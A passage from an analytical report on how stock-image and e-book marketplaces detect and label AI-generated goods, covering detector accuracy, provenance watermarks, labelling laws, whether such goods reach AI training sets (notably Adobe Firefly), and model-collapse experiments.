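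Adobe's limits vary by contributor. Adobe (2025) announced a weekly submission limit and a maximum number of files awaiting review, but published neither number. Contributors learn their own limit when they reach it. PetaPixel quotes Kneschke's account of an email, according to which the limits depend on past acceptance rates, sales and other factors. He also reported that waiting times had sometimes exceeded two months before Adobe introduced the limits.

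This formula allows more files in review for people whose pictures pass review and sell, whatever tools they use. It also favours established accounts, and treats a photographer who has just joined the same as a newcomer using an image generator. One newcomer complained on Adobe's forum that long-standing contributors could still have more than 2,000 files in review while new ones could hardly build a portfolio.

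Growth in generated images on Adobe Stock fell by more than half after April 2025. Effective limits could explain this, but Adobe was also rejecting more uploads as too similar to images it already had, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the two measures. In October 2025 a new contributor reported 306 accepted images and around 200 rejections, mostly for similarity.

Programs that look for similar pictures usually convert each image into a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists. Adobe hasn't described its method. Any such check compares what pictures show, regardless of how they were made, so it can reject a photographer's real sunset because the library is full of generated ones and accept a generated picture of bobbin lace. Developers might welcome fewer near-copies, but the check will reject more real photographs of common subjects as generated images of those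 subjects accumulate.

Kobo, an e-book retailer with its own self-publishing service, has gone furthest. Lopes (2026) reports in *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros* that Kobo rejected nearly half of the books submitted in 2025 because of AI use. Holloway puts the figure at 45% and reports that Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, wanted his staff to have more time for human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in a similar share of new Amazon e-books that year, 52.7%, so Kobo plausibly catches a large part of the generated books it receives. However, authors who expect a rejection may not submit, and nobody can tell how many of the rejected books were human-written without checking them.

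### What text detectors measure

A text detector estimates how closely a passage resembles the model output in its training data. It has no record of how the passage was written. Pangram, the detector used in both e-book studies, is a language model that assigns probabilities to each passage and combines them into a label for the whole text.

Pangram now makes very few mistakes on English text that is clearly human or clearly generated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample and caught every text from a set of recent models. However, a sample of 200 can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides a much larger test, with 20,100 web pages from before generated text was common. Pangram flagged two of them. An openly available detector flagged 1,593, about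 8%, and Pangram found no AI text in any of those.

In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the newer Pangram 4.1 detector had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of documents that were entirely AI-written. General-purpose models also did well, and their accuracy at identifying who supplied a text's prose and who supplied its ideas was strongly correlated with their general ability (0.94). Marketplaces may therefore soon not need a specialist detector.

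The results are weaker for AI translations, where Amazon's rule is most demanding. Translators may have to declare these books, but *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. The article also objects to treating a detector's score as proof of where a text came from, however accurate the detector is on average.

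Partly generated text is also harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, in which any AI label is almost certainly an error. The plain "AI" label was rarely wrong. Counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate tenfold, and counting "mixed" labels also raised Pangram's sharply. A marketplace that wants to catch a human-written novel with two generated chapters has to use those less reliable labels or run the detector on each chapter separately.

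Detection accuracy also depends on language. Pangram caught 70.8% of the non-English AI texts in the web study, and the open detector caught 36.3%. Detectors can disagree on English texts too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. The articles' true origin was unknown, so the 108 disagreements in the second group could be Pangram's false positives or GPTZero's misses.

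These tests all use text from people who weren't trying to evade a detector. A seller with money at stake might train a model on one author's style, as in the experiment Dibia cites, and escape detection almost entirely.

### How the share of generated goods changes a detector's reliability

Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A marketplace runs it on 1,000 new titles, of which 20% are generated:

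- Of the 200 generated titles, it flags 190 and misses 10.
- Of the 800 human titles, it wrongly flags 8.

Out of 198 flagged titles, 190 really are generated, so a flag is right 96% of the time. Now suppose that only 2% of the titles are generated:

- Of the 20 generated titles, it flags 19 and misses one.
- Of the 980 human titles, it wrongly flags about 10.

A flag is now right only about two times in three, although the detector hasn't changed. In general, if *g* is the share of items that are generated, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the probability that a flagged item is generated is

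*g* × *t* / (*g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

The false positive rate matters most when *g* is small. If Pangram performed on books as it did on the old web pages, it would wrongly flag one of the 980 human titles in only about one batch in ten. The open detector, with a false positive rate of 8%, would wrongly flag about 78 of them per batch, four times the number of generated titles.

One detector can be good enough for new travel guides, where generated books are common, and still be unfair to poets. The marketplace's response to a flag matters as much. A wrongly flagged human author loses an afternoon if Amazon asks for drafts, but can't sell the book there if Amazon rejects it.

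### Why images are harder

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.43 million images, including the output of 42 generators, to test image detectors under realistic conditions. They wrote a description of each real image and had several generators make images from it, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that generated images tend to show different subjects. They also selected a particularly difficult subset in which real and generated images closely resembled each other in subject and quality.

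The researchers then damaged the images in the ways that ordinary use does, putting each through a random chain drawn from 35 types of processing, including blurring, compression and colour changes. They scored detectors by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

On the difficult processed images, the best detector as supplied by its makers scored 0.550, barely better than chance. The best detector that Gushchin and colleagues retrained on their own collection scored 0.752. Results on older tests were a poor guide to performance on these images. The detector RINE, for example, scored 0.973 on one widely used benchmark but 0.443 on the difficult processed images. General-purpose models that accept images had a median score of 0.538, although this test covered openly available models and left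 out the strongest commercial ones.

Detection is easier for a marketplace than those figures imply, because contributors upload the file before anyone else has resized or compressed it. A retrained detector called DMID scored 0.985 on unprocessed images from the ordinary test set. But a detector with a high score can still miss many generated images if its threshold is badly set. On the output of one newer generator, DMID scored about 0.92 but caught only 35% of the images at its default threshold.

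Stock pictures may also be harder than average for detectors, because stock libraries require large files and detectors missed substantially more generated images in the two highest-resolution groups. Gushchin and colleagues removed pictures with stock-library watermarks or metadata from their real images, so their results don't directly measure performance on the photographs that Adobe or Getty sells.

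Detectors of AI-generated images become less accurate as new generators appear, until someone retrains them. Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, tried to make retraining routine. They collected 2,884 generated images that fact-checkers had written about and 5,439 images from 19 recent generators, and mixed in older examples so that the detectors would stay accurate on those too. The updates raised the average accuracy of two leading detectors by 9.14% and 8%.

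Adobe has a far better supply of examples in the hundreds of millions of images that contributors have declared as AI-generated. Images from new generators arrive as soon as contributors start to use them, so Adobe could keep a detector current with them. But these images come from honest contributors, so a detector trained on them might miss the tools and editing habits of people who conceal their use of AI.

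Human moderators still review every submission. They look for extra fingers and impossible anatomy, though these clues become less useful each year. Adobe says upload limits help manage the volume.

### Marks that travel with the file

A marketplace can look for a mark that the generator put in an image instead of guessing the image's origin from its appearance. Two kinds of mark are in wide use.

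The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a standard for signed provenance records. When a program such as Adobe's Firefly creates an image, it writes a short record of the tool, the time and the action. It also computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate. If another program that supports the standard crops the image, it adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

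A valid signature shows that a particular company vouched for the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated image. A file without a record could be a 1998 slide scan or a generated picture whose record someone deleted.

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks images by using one neural network to make tiny, invisible changes to the pixels and another to detect them. In text, when a language model has several plausible next words, SynthID uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. A program with the key can then check whether a long passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. The watermark is harder to detect in text that allows few such choices, such as a list of ingredients.

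The methods fail in different circumstances:

| What happens to the file | Signed record | Invisible image watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing or cropping | Survives if the software supports the standard | Usually survives moderate changes |
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Upload to a site that strips metadata | Lost | Usually survives |
| Redrawing by another image model | Lost unless that program adds a new record | Often damaged or lost |
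| Made with a tool that adds no mark | Never present | Never present |

Anyone can read a signed record with free software, but reading a watermark usually requires a detector from the company that made the watermark. A marketplace would need access to every company's detector to check for all their watermarks. Some systems combine the two by using a watermark to find a copy of the signed record in an online database, which recovers the record after a screenshot has removed it.

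The last row of the table matters most to marketplaces, because a seller who runs an open image generator at home can delete the step that adds a watermark. Watermarks can also leave traces that a detector mistakes for signs of generation, which is why Gushchin and colleagues included them among their types of damage. A photographer who watermarks real pictures to protect them may therefore make them look more suspicious to a detector.

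### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require such marks, mostly from the companies that make generators.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act also requires professional users to disclose *deepfakes*, meaning realistic generated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events. This rule may cover a seller's picture of an invented Lisbon harbour, but it probably doesn't cover a picture of an invented judge, and it doesn't cover a generated romance novel.

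The legislature moved the start date of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in their images, video and audio, but not text. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also look for provenance data and show users what they find. The law defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines, so a stock library or a bookshop doesn't obviously qualify.

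China's labelling rules, which cover text as well as images, have applied since 1 September 2025. They place more of the duty on the people and sites that distribute content. Providers of AI generators must add visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and tag an item as generated if they find a hidden label, possibly generated if the user declared it, and suspected of being generated if they find only other traces.

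These laws do not require Adobe or Amazon to check the origin of everything they sell to customers in Europe or America. The laws should still make marks more common in files from the big commercial generators, and a marketplace that keeps the original uploads could read those marks. The laws will do little about older images, because hundreds of millions of generated pictures reached Adobe Stock before the European and Californian duties began.

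### Which labels a developer can read

A label is useful for training data only if it reaches the developer along with the item, and crawlers and licensees receive different ones.

| Label | Crawler | Licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe's declaration | Only if it collects that part of the item's page | Yes, if the contract includes it |
| Amazon's declaration | No | Only if Amazon passes it on |
| Disclosure in an Etsy description | Yes, if the seller wrote one | Yes |
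| Signed record | Only if the preview image still contains it | Yes, if the marketplace kept the original file |
| Invisible watermark | Often, with the right detector | Yes, with the right detector |

Marketplaces normally shrink and recompress a picture to make its preview, which can remove the record before a crawler arrives. The law firm that licenses the judge's portrait may then resize it again for its home page. If the generator added a watermark, it is the only mark in the table with a good chance of surviving these changes.

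Books are worse off than pictures, because a plain copy of the words leaves any signed record behind and Amazon keeps the authors' answers.

Licensees also have to ask for the field containing the declaration. A spreadsheet of titles and keywords from Adobe would omit it, and because of Adobe's instructions on titles, nothing else in the spreadsheet would indicate what was declared.

### A test of the labels

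Adobe could use marks from generators to check its contributors' honesty. Suppose that it examined the original files of 100,000 declared images from the past year and found a generator's signed record or watermark in 30% of them. Suppose it then found such marks in 1.5% of 100,000 undeclared images from the same period. If undeclared generated images carried marks as often as declared ones, the share of undeclared images that were in fact generated would be

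1.5% / 30% = 5%.

Adobe would have to exclude permitted edits, such as extended backgrounds. A signed record can distinguish these edits from images generated entirely by a model.

The estimate would probably be too low, because contributors who hide that an image is generated also have a reason to strip its marks. Asking the contributors of a few hundred undeclared, unmarked images for their original files would show by how much. If many failed to provide them, it would mean that contributors who hide an image's origin also tend to strip its marks, and that developers shouldn't treat an unlabelled picture as a photograph.

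A separate experiment is needed to test whether the labels are still attached when images reach a developer. With Adobe's permission, researchers could upload 500 photographs and 500 generated images, all with signed records and half also with watermarks. They would then crawl each image from its preview page and from a test website that had licensed it, and also obtain it through a bulk delivery, as a licensee would. Counting the labels left in each copy would show how much of the marketplace's information about the images reaches developers.

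## Whether generated goods reach training sets

Missing labels matter only if the goods end up in training sets. Most developers keep them secret, so the evidence comes from a few open collections, the summaries that European law now requires, journalism and lawsuits. The evidence shows that Adobe trained at least one commercial model, Firefly, on generated images from a marketplace. For books and crawled pictures, it mostly supports estimates of how much generated material could have entered training sets.

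### Crawled pictures

The best-documented image collection is LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, describes how the German non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies billions of web pages. LAION searched these pages for pictures with an *ALT text*, a short description that a site's owner can add for blind visitors who use screen readers. A model called CLIP scored how well each text matched its picture, and LAION kept the pairs that scored above a cutoff of about 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language.

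This recipe favours shops because sellers often write ALT text for their pictures, knowing that search engines use it, while fewer than 40% of pictures on the web have any. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, supplied 140 million pairs, or 2.4% of the collection. In *coyo square 10M*, another open collection, the caption for a painting-by-numbers kit from one shop includes the words "Hand Painted On Canvas Abstract Oil Painting". The record gives the picture's address, its size and some automatic scores, but not who or what made the image.

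Willison, in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, describes a searchable database of about 12 million pictures from the collection, chosen for their high scores for visual appeal. Their web addresses show how much came from marketplaces:

| Source | Pictures | Share of the 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stock and photo sites together | 922,000 | 7.6% |
| of which 123RF | 497,000 | 4.1% |
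| of which Adobe Stock | 171,000 | 1.4% |
| Fine Art America (prints and posters) | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| Redbubble (printed goods) | 90,000 | 0.7% |
| Etsy | 47,000 | 0.4% |

Almost none of these pictures can be generated goods, because LAION released its collection in 2022 and Adobe Stock began accepting generated images that December. But a developer who used the same method today would collect pictures from the same sites. If Adobe Stock again supplied 1.4% of the pictures, and 48% of those were generated, its generated pictures would make up about 0.7% of the new collection. The other sites would add more, but nobody has measured how much.

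Stock image previews usually have the library's name printed across them, which makes them poor training material. LAION estimated the probability that each picture had such a watermark, and the later stages of Stable Diffusion's training left out those likely to have one. A filter like this removes many pictures copied directly from a library, but not the clean copies on buyers' websites.

### Licensed pictures

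Wolff notes that stock libraries now license their files and descriptions for AI training. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Shutterstock's agreements with OpenAI and LG exclude generated images. Excluding them would make little difference at Shutterstock, where Bauernschmitt counted 1.7% of the catalogue as generated, but a large one to anyone who licensed all of Adobe Stock.

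European law offers a limited view of such deals. Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the EU's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* provides a form for it.

Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers an image generator that Getty offers with Bria, an AI company that licenses its training data. Bria trained it on 479 million licensed images from Getty and other partners, the latest from June 2025. Every licensor must guarantee that its images are "original and human-created", and Bria audits its partners periodically. Bria also records each image's origin, so it could withdraw a supplier's images if they turned out to be generated.

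The guarantee is the clearest exclusion of generated goods that any developer has published, but it depends on what the licensor knows. Getty rejects generated uploads and inspects what it receives. However, Bria's other partners must have supplied a large part of the 479 million, since Bauernschmitt put Getty's holdings at 273 million pictures, most of them news photographs. A library that relies on its contributors' honesty can sign the same guarantee in good faith and still deliver generated images that contributors didn't declare.

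### Firefly

Adobe's case is the only one with a published figure. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on generated images, including some from rivals whose methods it had contrasted with its own. Shibu, in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*, adds from the Bloomberg report that contributors had uploaded pictures from Midjourney and other generators to Adobe Stock, and that Adobe had paid them a training bonus. Some Adobe employees had objected from the early stages of Firefly's development. Adobe replied that images from other companies' generators made up only 5% of Firefly's training images.

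At the time, Adobe Stock held 57 million images labelled as generated, 14% of its total and close to Kneschke's 15% for May 2024. So the training share was about a third of the catalogue share. Adobe may have trained on an earlier copy of the library, when fewer images were generated (Kneschke's figure for May 2023 was 2.5%). It may also have chosen among the uploads, or added enough public-domain pictures to lower the generated share. Adobe didn't say which version of Firefly its reply described, and it counted only images from other companies' generators, not any that contributors had made with Firefly.

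Adobe still considers generated uploads for training, and contributors still can't opt out. According to Adobe (2026), the bonus it paid on 17 September 2026 covered photographs, videos, vector drawings, illustrations and generative AI content "considered for training" between June 2025 and June 2026. Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) used the same phrase for the year before, but the 2024 announcement that PetaPixel quoted referred to generated content "used for training". Adobe may not have used every image it considered, and it doesn't publish how many it considered or how many it used.

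In a reply beneath the 2025 announcement, one of the forum's volunteer experts told a contributor that Adobe trains Firefly only on items that customers have already licensed. If so, the share of generated items in Firefly's data would follow their share of sales rather than their 48% share of the catalogue, and the hundreds of thousands of unsold sunset images would be excluded. Adobe hasn't confirmed this, although the size of each bonus does depend on the number of licences sold.

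Adobe says it trains Firefly only on licensed content and public-domain content whose copyright has expired. A Midjourney picture that a contributor uploads to Adobe Stock is licensed content, so Adobe's statement does not limit how much of the training data is AI-generated.

The European forms don't close this gap. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5 reports more than a billion training images, with data up to September 2025. Adobe answered yes to a question about synthetic data and named its own models as the source. But the question covers only data that a provider made or had others make for it, so it excludes a generated picture that a stranger uploaded to Adobe Stock. The summary doesn't mention Adobe Stock by name. AIAL's *Adobe Firefly* (2026), an evaluation by a Dublin research lab, gave the whole document 72% for transparency but its section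 on private data sources only 16.5%.

Adobe's figure of "more than a billion" sets a rough upper limit on the share of declared AI images in its training data. Adobe Stock gained about 11 million declared images a month between the counts of April 2025 and March 2026, so it probably held about 370 million in September 2025. If Adobe had trained on all of them, they would have made up at most 37% of the data. The true share could be far lower, since "more than a billion" may mean several billion. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for a video model released in August, gives the same minimum for data up to May 2026 and also lists synthetic images and video from Adobe's own systems.

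Adobe lets contributors upload images they made with Firefly if the images meet its rules, and it may train later versions of Firefly on them. Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* reported in November 2026 that the Firefly app now also offers models from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and others, whose training data Adobe's assurances don't cover. "Made in Firefly" therefore no longer identifies the model that generated an image.

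### Books

Lawsuits have revealed more about the use of books than developers have disclosed voluntarily. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that authors brought against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup described in June 2025 how Anthropic had assembled its library. The company downloaded Books3, a pirated set of nearly 200,000 titles, in early 2021, then at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

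All of these downloads happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the seven million copies can contain hardly any generated text. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. These could have included a generated paperback, but that seems unlikely, because second-hand books are mostly old and few people resell self-published travel guides that sold almost no copies.

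*Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case, showed that Meta was still downloading books in 2024 through Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirate libraries. Books downloaded then can include titles from 2023 and later. Volunteers fill these libraries with books that somebody wanted to read, which probably keeps out most e-books with no ratings, but perhaps not a generated romance that sold 80,000 copies.

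The known book collections are only those that came out in court, and most of them predate the spread of AI-generated books. A developer who wants a model to know about recent subjects has to obtain recent books, and their publication dates don't rule out generated text.

### The generated share of the web

Crawlers also collect text, including product descriptions, book samples and the websites of people who use chatbots. The only measurement of the generated share of marketplace pages in a crawl is Frey and Ethayarajh's small test of Etsy descriptions. Several teams have measured the generated share of the web as a whole, with results ranging from 10% to 74%.

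The most careful measurement is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The study ran the pages through detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, which it allowed to vary by language, text length and type of site. It estimated that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

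*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The larger study's figure for English-language pages was 32.8%. The gap is partly because Bestvater and colleagues looked for "significant" signs, while the larger study included any page that a model had edited and added an allowance for text that detectors miss. The teams also seem to have set the detector differently. On pages from before ChatGPT, it flagged only about 1% for Bestvater and colleagues, according to Pew Research Center, their employer, and substantially more in the larger study before correction. A stricter setting wrongly flags less human writing but misses more generated text.

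Both figures cover everything in the archive, including pages people wrote ten years ago. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covered only English articles and found that about half of the new ones were written mostly by AI, a share that has barely moved since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, averaged the results of three detectors and tested each on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, of which they wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8%.

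The 74% figure comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025). Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Its researchers ran their own detector on 900,000 English pages, one from each website, that the company's crawler had first found in April 2025. The detector found some AI text on 74.2% of the pages. It classified only 2.5% as "pure AI", 25.8% as "pure human", and the rest as a mixture.

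The share of AI text on the mixed pages varied widely. It was 71% to 99% on 15.5% of them, 41% to 70% on another 20.5%, and 11% to 40% on 25.9%. The remaining 38% must have had less than 11%. Taking the middle of each band, and counting the human and pure AI pages too, gives an average of about 26% AI text per page. That is about a third of what a reader would infer by taking the headline to mean "74% of the web is AI".

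Sampling one page per site also pushes the number up, because it gives a hairdresser's blog the same weight as a national newspaper, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found AI text more common on the least-linked sites (27.5% of pages) than on the most-linked (11.6%). Law also gave no error rates for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to start selling. If it often flagged human writing as partly AI, the "any AI" figure would be inflated most.

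Wang nonetheless cites the 74% figure at the start of his paper on contamination as an epidemic, cautioning that it is a projection. He also used prevalence figures from the same source to estimate how quickly collections become contaminated. The estimated rate would be different if he had counted words instead of pages with any AI text.

| Study | Pages counted | Generated means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
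| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages, August 2026 | Any page written or edited by a model | 24% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 50% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

All four studies measured text, so generated pictures don't count toward any of these shares. At least two would have excluded an Etsy listing with a generated picture of a fox and two lines typed by its seller. Graphite kept only articles of at least 100 words, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

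Some of the web's AI text has already entered training sets. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined FineWeb and Nemotron, two large open text collections that developers train on, and reports that a detector's average estimate of AI text in both was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. Their makers had already filtered both collections, so the filters evidently let generated text through. Researchers can avoid the problem by using old crawls. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), for example, used a pool from before 2023 and assumed that it contained little AI text.

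### An upper limit on exposure

For pictures, the simplest limit compares the supply of generated goods with the size of the pool. Kneschke counted 313 million generated images on Adobe Stock in April 2025. If a crawler had copied every one of them into a raw pool of 10 billion pictures, they would have made up

313 million / 10 billion ≈ 3%.

With the March 2026 count of 432.5 million images, the share would be just over 4%. The calculation assumes that each image appears once and that Adobe Stock is the only source. The first assumption fails when several buyers publish the same picture, although developers usually remove duplicates. The second leaves out generated images that people posted elsewhere without trying to sell them, so 3% is a limit on this marketplace's contribution, not on total contamination.

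Filtering can raise or lower the share of generated pictures. If they pass the filters twice as often as other pictures, perhaps because their captions fit them better, a 3% share becomes about 6%. The choice of threshold matters too. Buschek and Thorp found that raising LAION's CLIP threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, three times the number of generated images on Adobe Stock in April 2025.

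A similar limit for e-books needs more assumptions, all chosen to make the share large:

- The generated books are the 1.62 million e-books of 2025 with AI text, from Reimers and Waldfogel's shares.
- Each has 50,000 words, and a model wrote all of them. Many guides are much shorter, and many novels are only partly generated.
- Four tokens correspond to three words.
- The developer obtains every book and trains on it once.
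- The rest of the training set is 15 trillion tokens, the approximate size that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. Newer sets may well be larger.

The books then contain 81 billion words, or 108 billion tokens, which is about 0.7% of the total. If the average length is 20,000 words, the share falls to 0.3%. Developers sometimes repeat material they consider good, and repeating each book five times would raise the 0.7% share to about 3.5%.

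For a general language model, generated books are probably a smaller source of contamination than ordinary web pages, which can be collected without buying anything. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.59 billion pages with a usable amount of text. If each has 500 words and 24% contain AI text, as in August 2026, the pages with AI text hold about 190 billion words, more than twice as many as the e-books. Not all of those words are generated, but the same is true of the e-books.

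### Why the average can mislead

Generated goods are not spread evenly over a training set, because sellers make what they expect to sell. Suppose that the subjects stock sellers favour make up a tenth of the 10 billion pictures, and that all 313 million generated images fall within them. The generated share is then 31% for those subjects and zero for everything else, although the average is still 3%. (The tenth is invented.)

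Such clustering does the most harm where real material is scarce, as with bobbin lace. Real material is naturally scarce for recent subjects, because every page about an event in 2025 was written after ChatGPT's release, and more than a third of such recent pages show signs of AI. A model's knowledge of that year depends on this newer, more heavily generated part of the web, however many old pages the developer has kept.

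Books make up a small part of the words in a training set but supply much of its long, connected text. If a developer added all 1.62 million of 2025's AI e-books to a library of seven million older books, the AI e-books would make up 19% of the titles. They would be concentrated in travel, computing and business.

The last stage of training also has a strong influence on what an image model draws. Stable Diffusion's developers finished its training on about 600 million pictures that a program had scored highly for appearance. Buschek and Thorp found that the program's makers had trained it partly on users' ratings of generated images, from a set of 238,000 that included early Stable Diffusion output. A filter trained on such ratings may favor generated pictures. If so, generated goods would be more common in the last stage of training than in the unfiltered pool. No one has tested this on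 a collection from after 2022.

### What developers could disclose

Adobe could show whether generated images reach Firefly's training sets by publishing, for each model, the number of training images that contributors had declared as generated. It already holds these declarations. Breaking this number down by subject would show how much the images cluster, and counting the declared images that were "considered" but not used would show how many Adobe's selection removes.

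A small change to the European form would extend this to other companies. The form could ask whether licensed or crawled material included items that suppliers had declared as generated or a detector had flagged, and how many remained after filtering. Developers would also need to state how often they repeated each source in training, because repeating a tenth of the data five times gives it more than a tenth of the weight. For books, a table of titles by publication year and how they were obtained (bought, licensed, scanned or downloaded) would be enough to show whether a collection could contain generated work.

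Developers who consider the share of generated items commercially sensitive could let an outside auditor check 10,000 random items from the final training set. If 5% were generated, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. The auditor could rely mainly on detectors for English text. Detectors aren't accurate enough for images, so the auditor would have to trace each one to its source page or contributor and report those of unknown origin separately.

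## What training on generated data does to a model

Adobe has trained Firefly partly on generated images from its own marketplace, but it hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without them. The evidence of harm comes from experiments in which researchers train models in successive rounds, with each new model learning partly or wholly from the previous model's output, and from proofs about simplified versions of this process.

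### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known chain on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They scored it by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34.

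The researchers then had the model write a replacement for its own training set. It read each passage of 64 tokens and predicted the next 64 tokens, and the predictions formed an artificial collection as large as the original. The next model trained on that collection and wrote another. The researchers ran the whole chain five times. When they kept none of the real articles, the models lost accuracy, though the paper describes the amount ambiguously as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they added back a random 10% of the real data at each round, the loss was minor.

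The decline is easier to see in the sample texts than in the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture, and the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that such repetition might be causing the decline, so they penalised the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity then rose to about double its original value.

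The experiment was small even by the standards of its time. Its models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, so rare wording probably disappeared faster than it would have if the models had sampled words in proportion to their probability.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, did the equivalent for pictures. They trained every model from scratch, mainly a face generator called StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model that drew handwritten digits, and compared three diets:

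- only generated pictures, from the second round on
- generated pictures plus the same fixed set of real ones each time
- generated pictures plus a new batch of real ones each time

When models trained only on generated pictures, the faces they produced developed a cross-hatched texture that grew stronger with each round, and by the tenth round the digits were unreadable. Keeping a fixed set of real pictures in the training data slowed the decline but did not stop it. A large enough supply of new real pictures did stop it, and quality then settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and generated pictures, not on the quality of the first model. Image developers have since complained of a "plastic" texture in the output of models trained on generated pictures.

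Alemohammad and colleagues also tested a setting, found in many image generators, that favours typical output over unusual output. When they turned it up, the pictures stayed realistic but lost variety faster. The digits remained legible, but by the end the models drew essentially one version of each. This finding matters more for marketplaces than their other one, because most people who generate pictures keep the good ones, which has much the same effect as the setting.

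### Why rare cases disappear first

Rare kinds of picture can vanish even if a model draws every kind exactly as often as it saw it, because its output is a finite sample. If a kind makes up a fraction *q* of the training set and the model generates *M* pictures, the chance that none of them is of that kind is

(1 − *q*)^*M*.

The chance that a library contains no such pictures is about 37% when the expected number is one, and about 2% when it is four, as with the photographs of a blind judge reading Braille. But the number drifts from one library to the next, say from three to five to one, and once it reaches zero, no later model can produce such pictures again.

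If a woman appears in four photographs in an image library, and a model's output repeatedly replaces that library, she may eventually disappear from it. Assuming each picture of her leaves a random number of copies in the next library, one on average, the chance that she has disappeared is about 29% after five rounds and 50% after ten. If she starts with forty photographs, the chance after ten rounds is about 0.1%. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that the number of rounds a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

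If the chain of models continued forever, every kind of item but one would drop out. Measurements also lose their variety. If each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the curve eventually has no width. Suresh and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly *n* rounds when each round has *n* samples. With a million samples per round, that is far more rounds than anyone will run, so complete collapse of this type only shows the direction of change, but the early loss of rare items can happen in practice.

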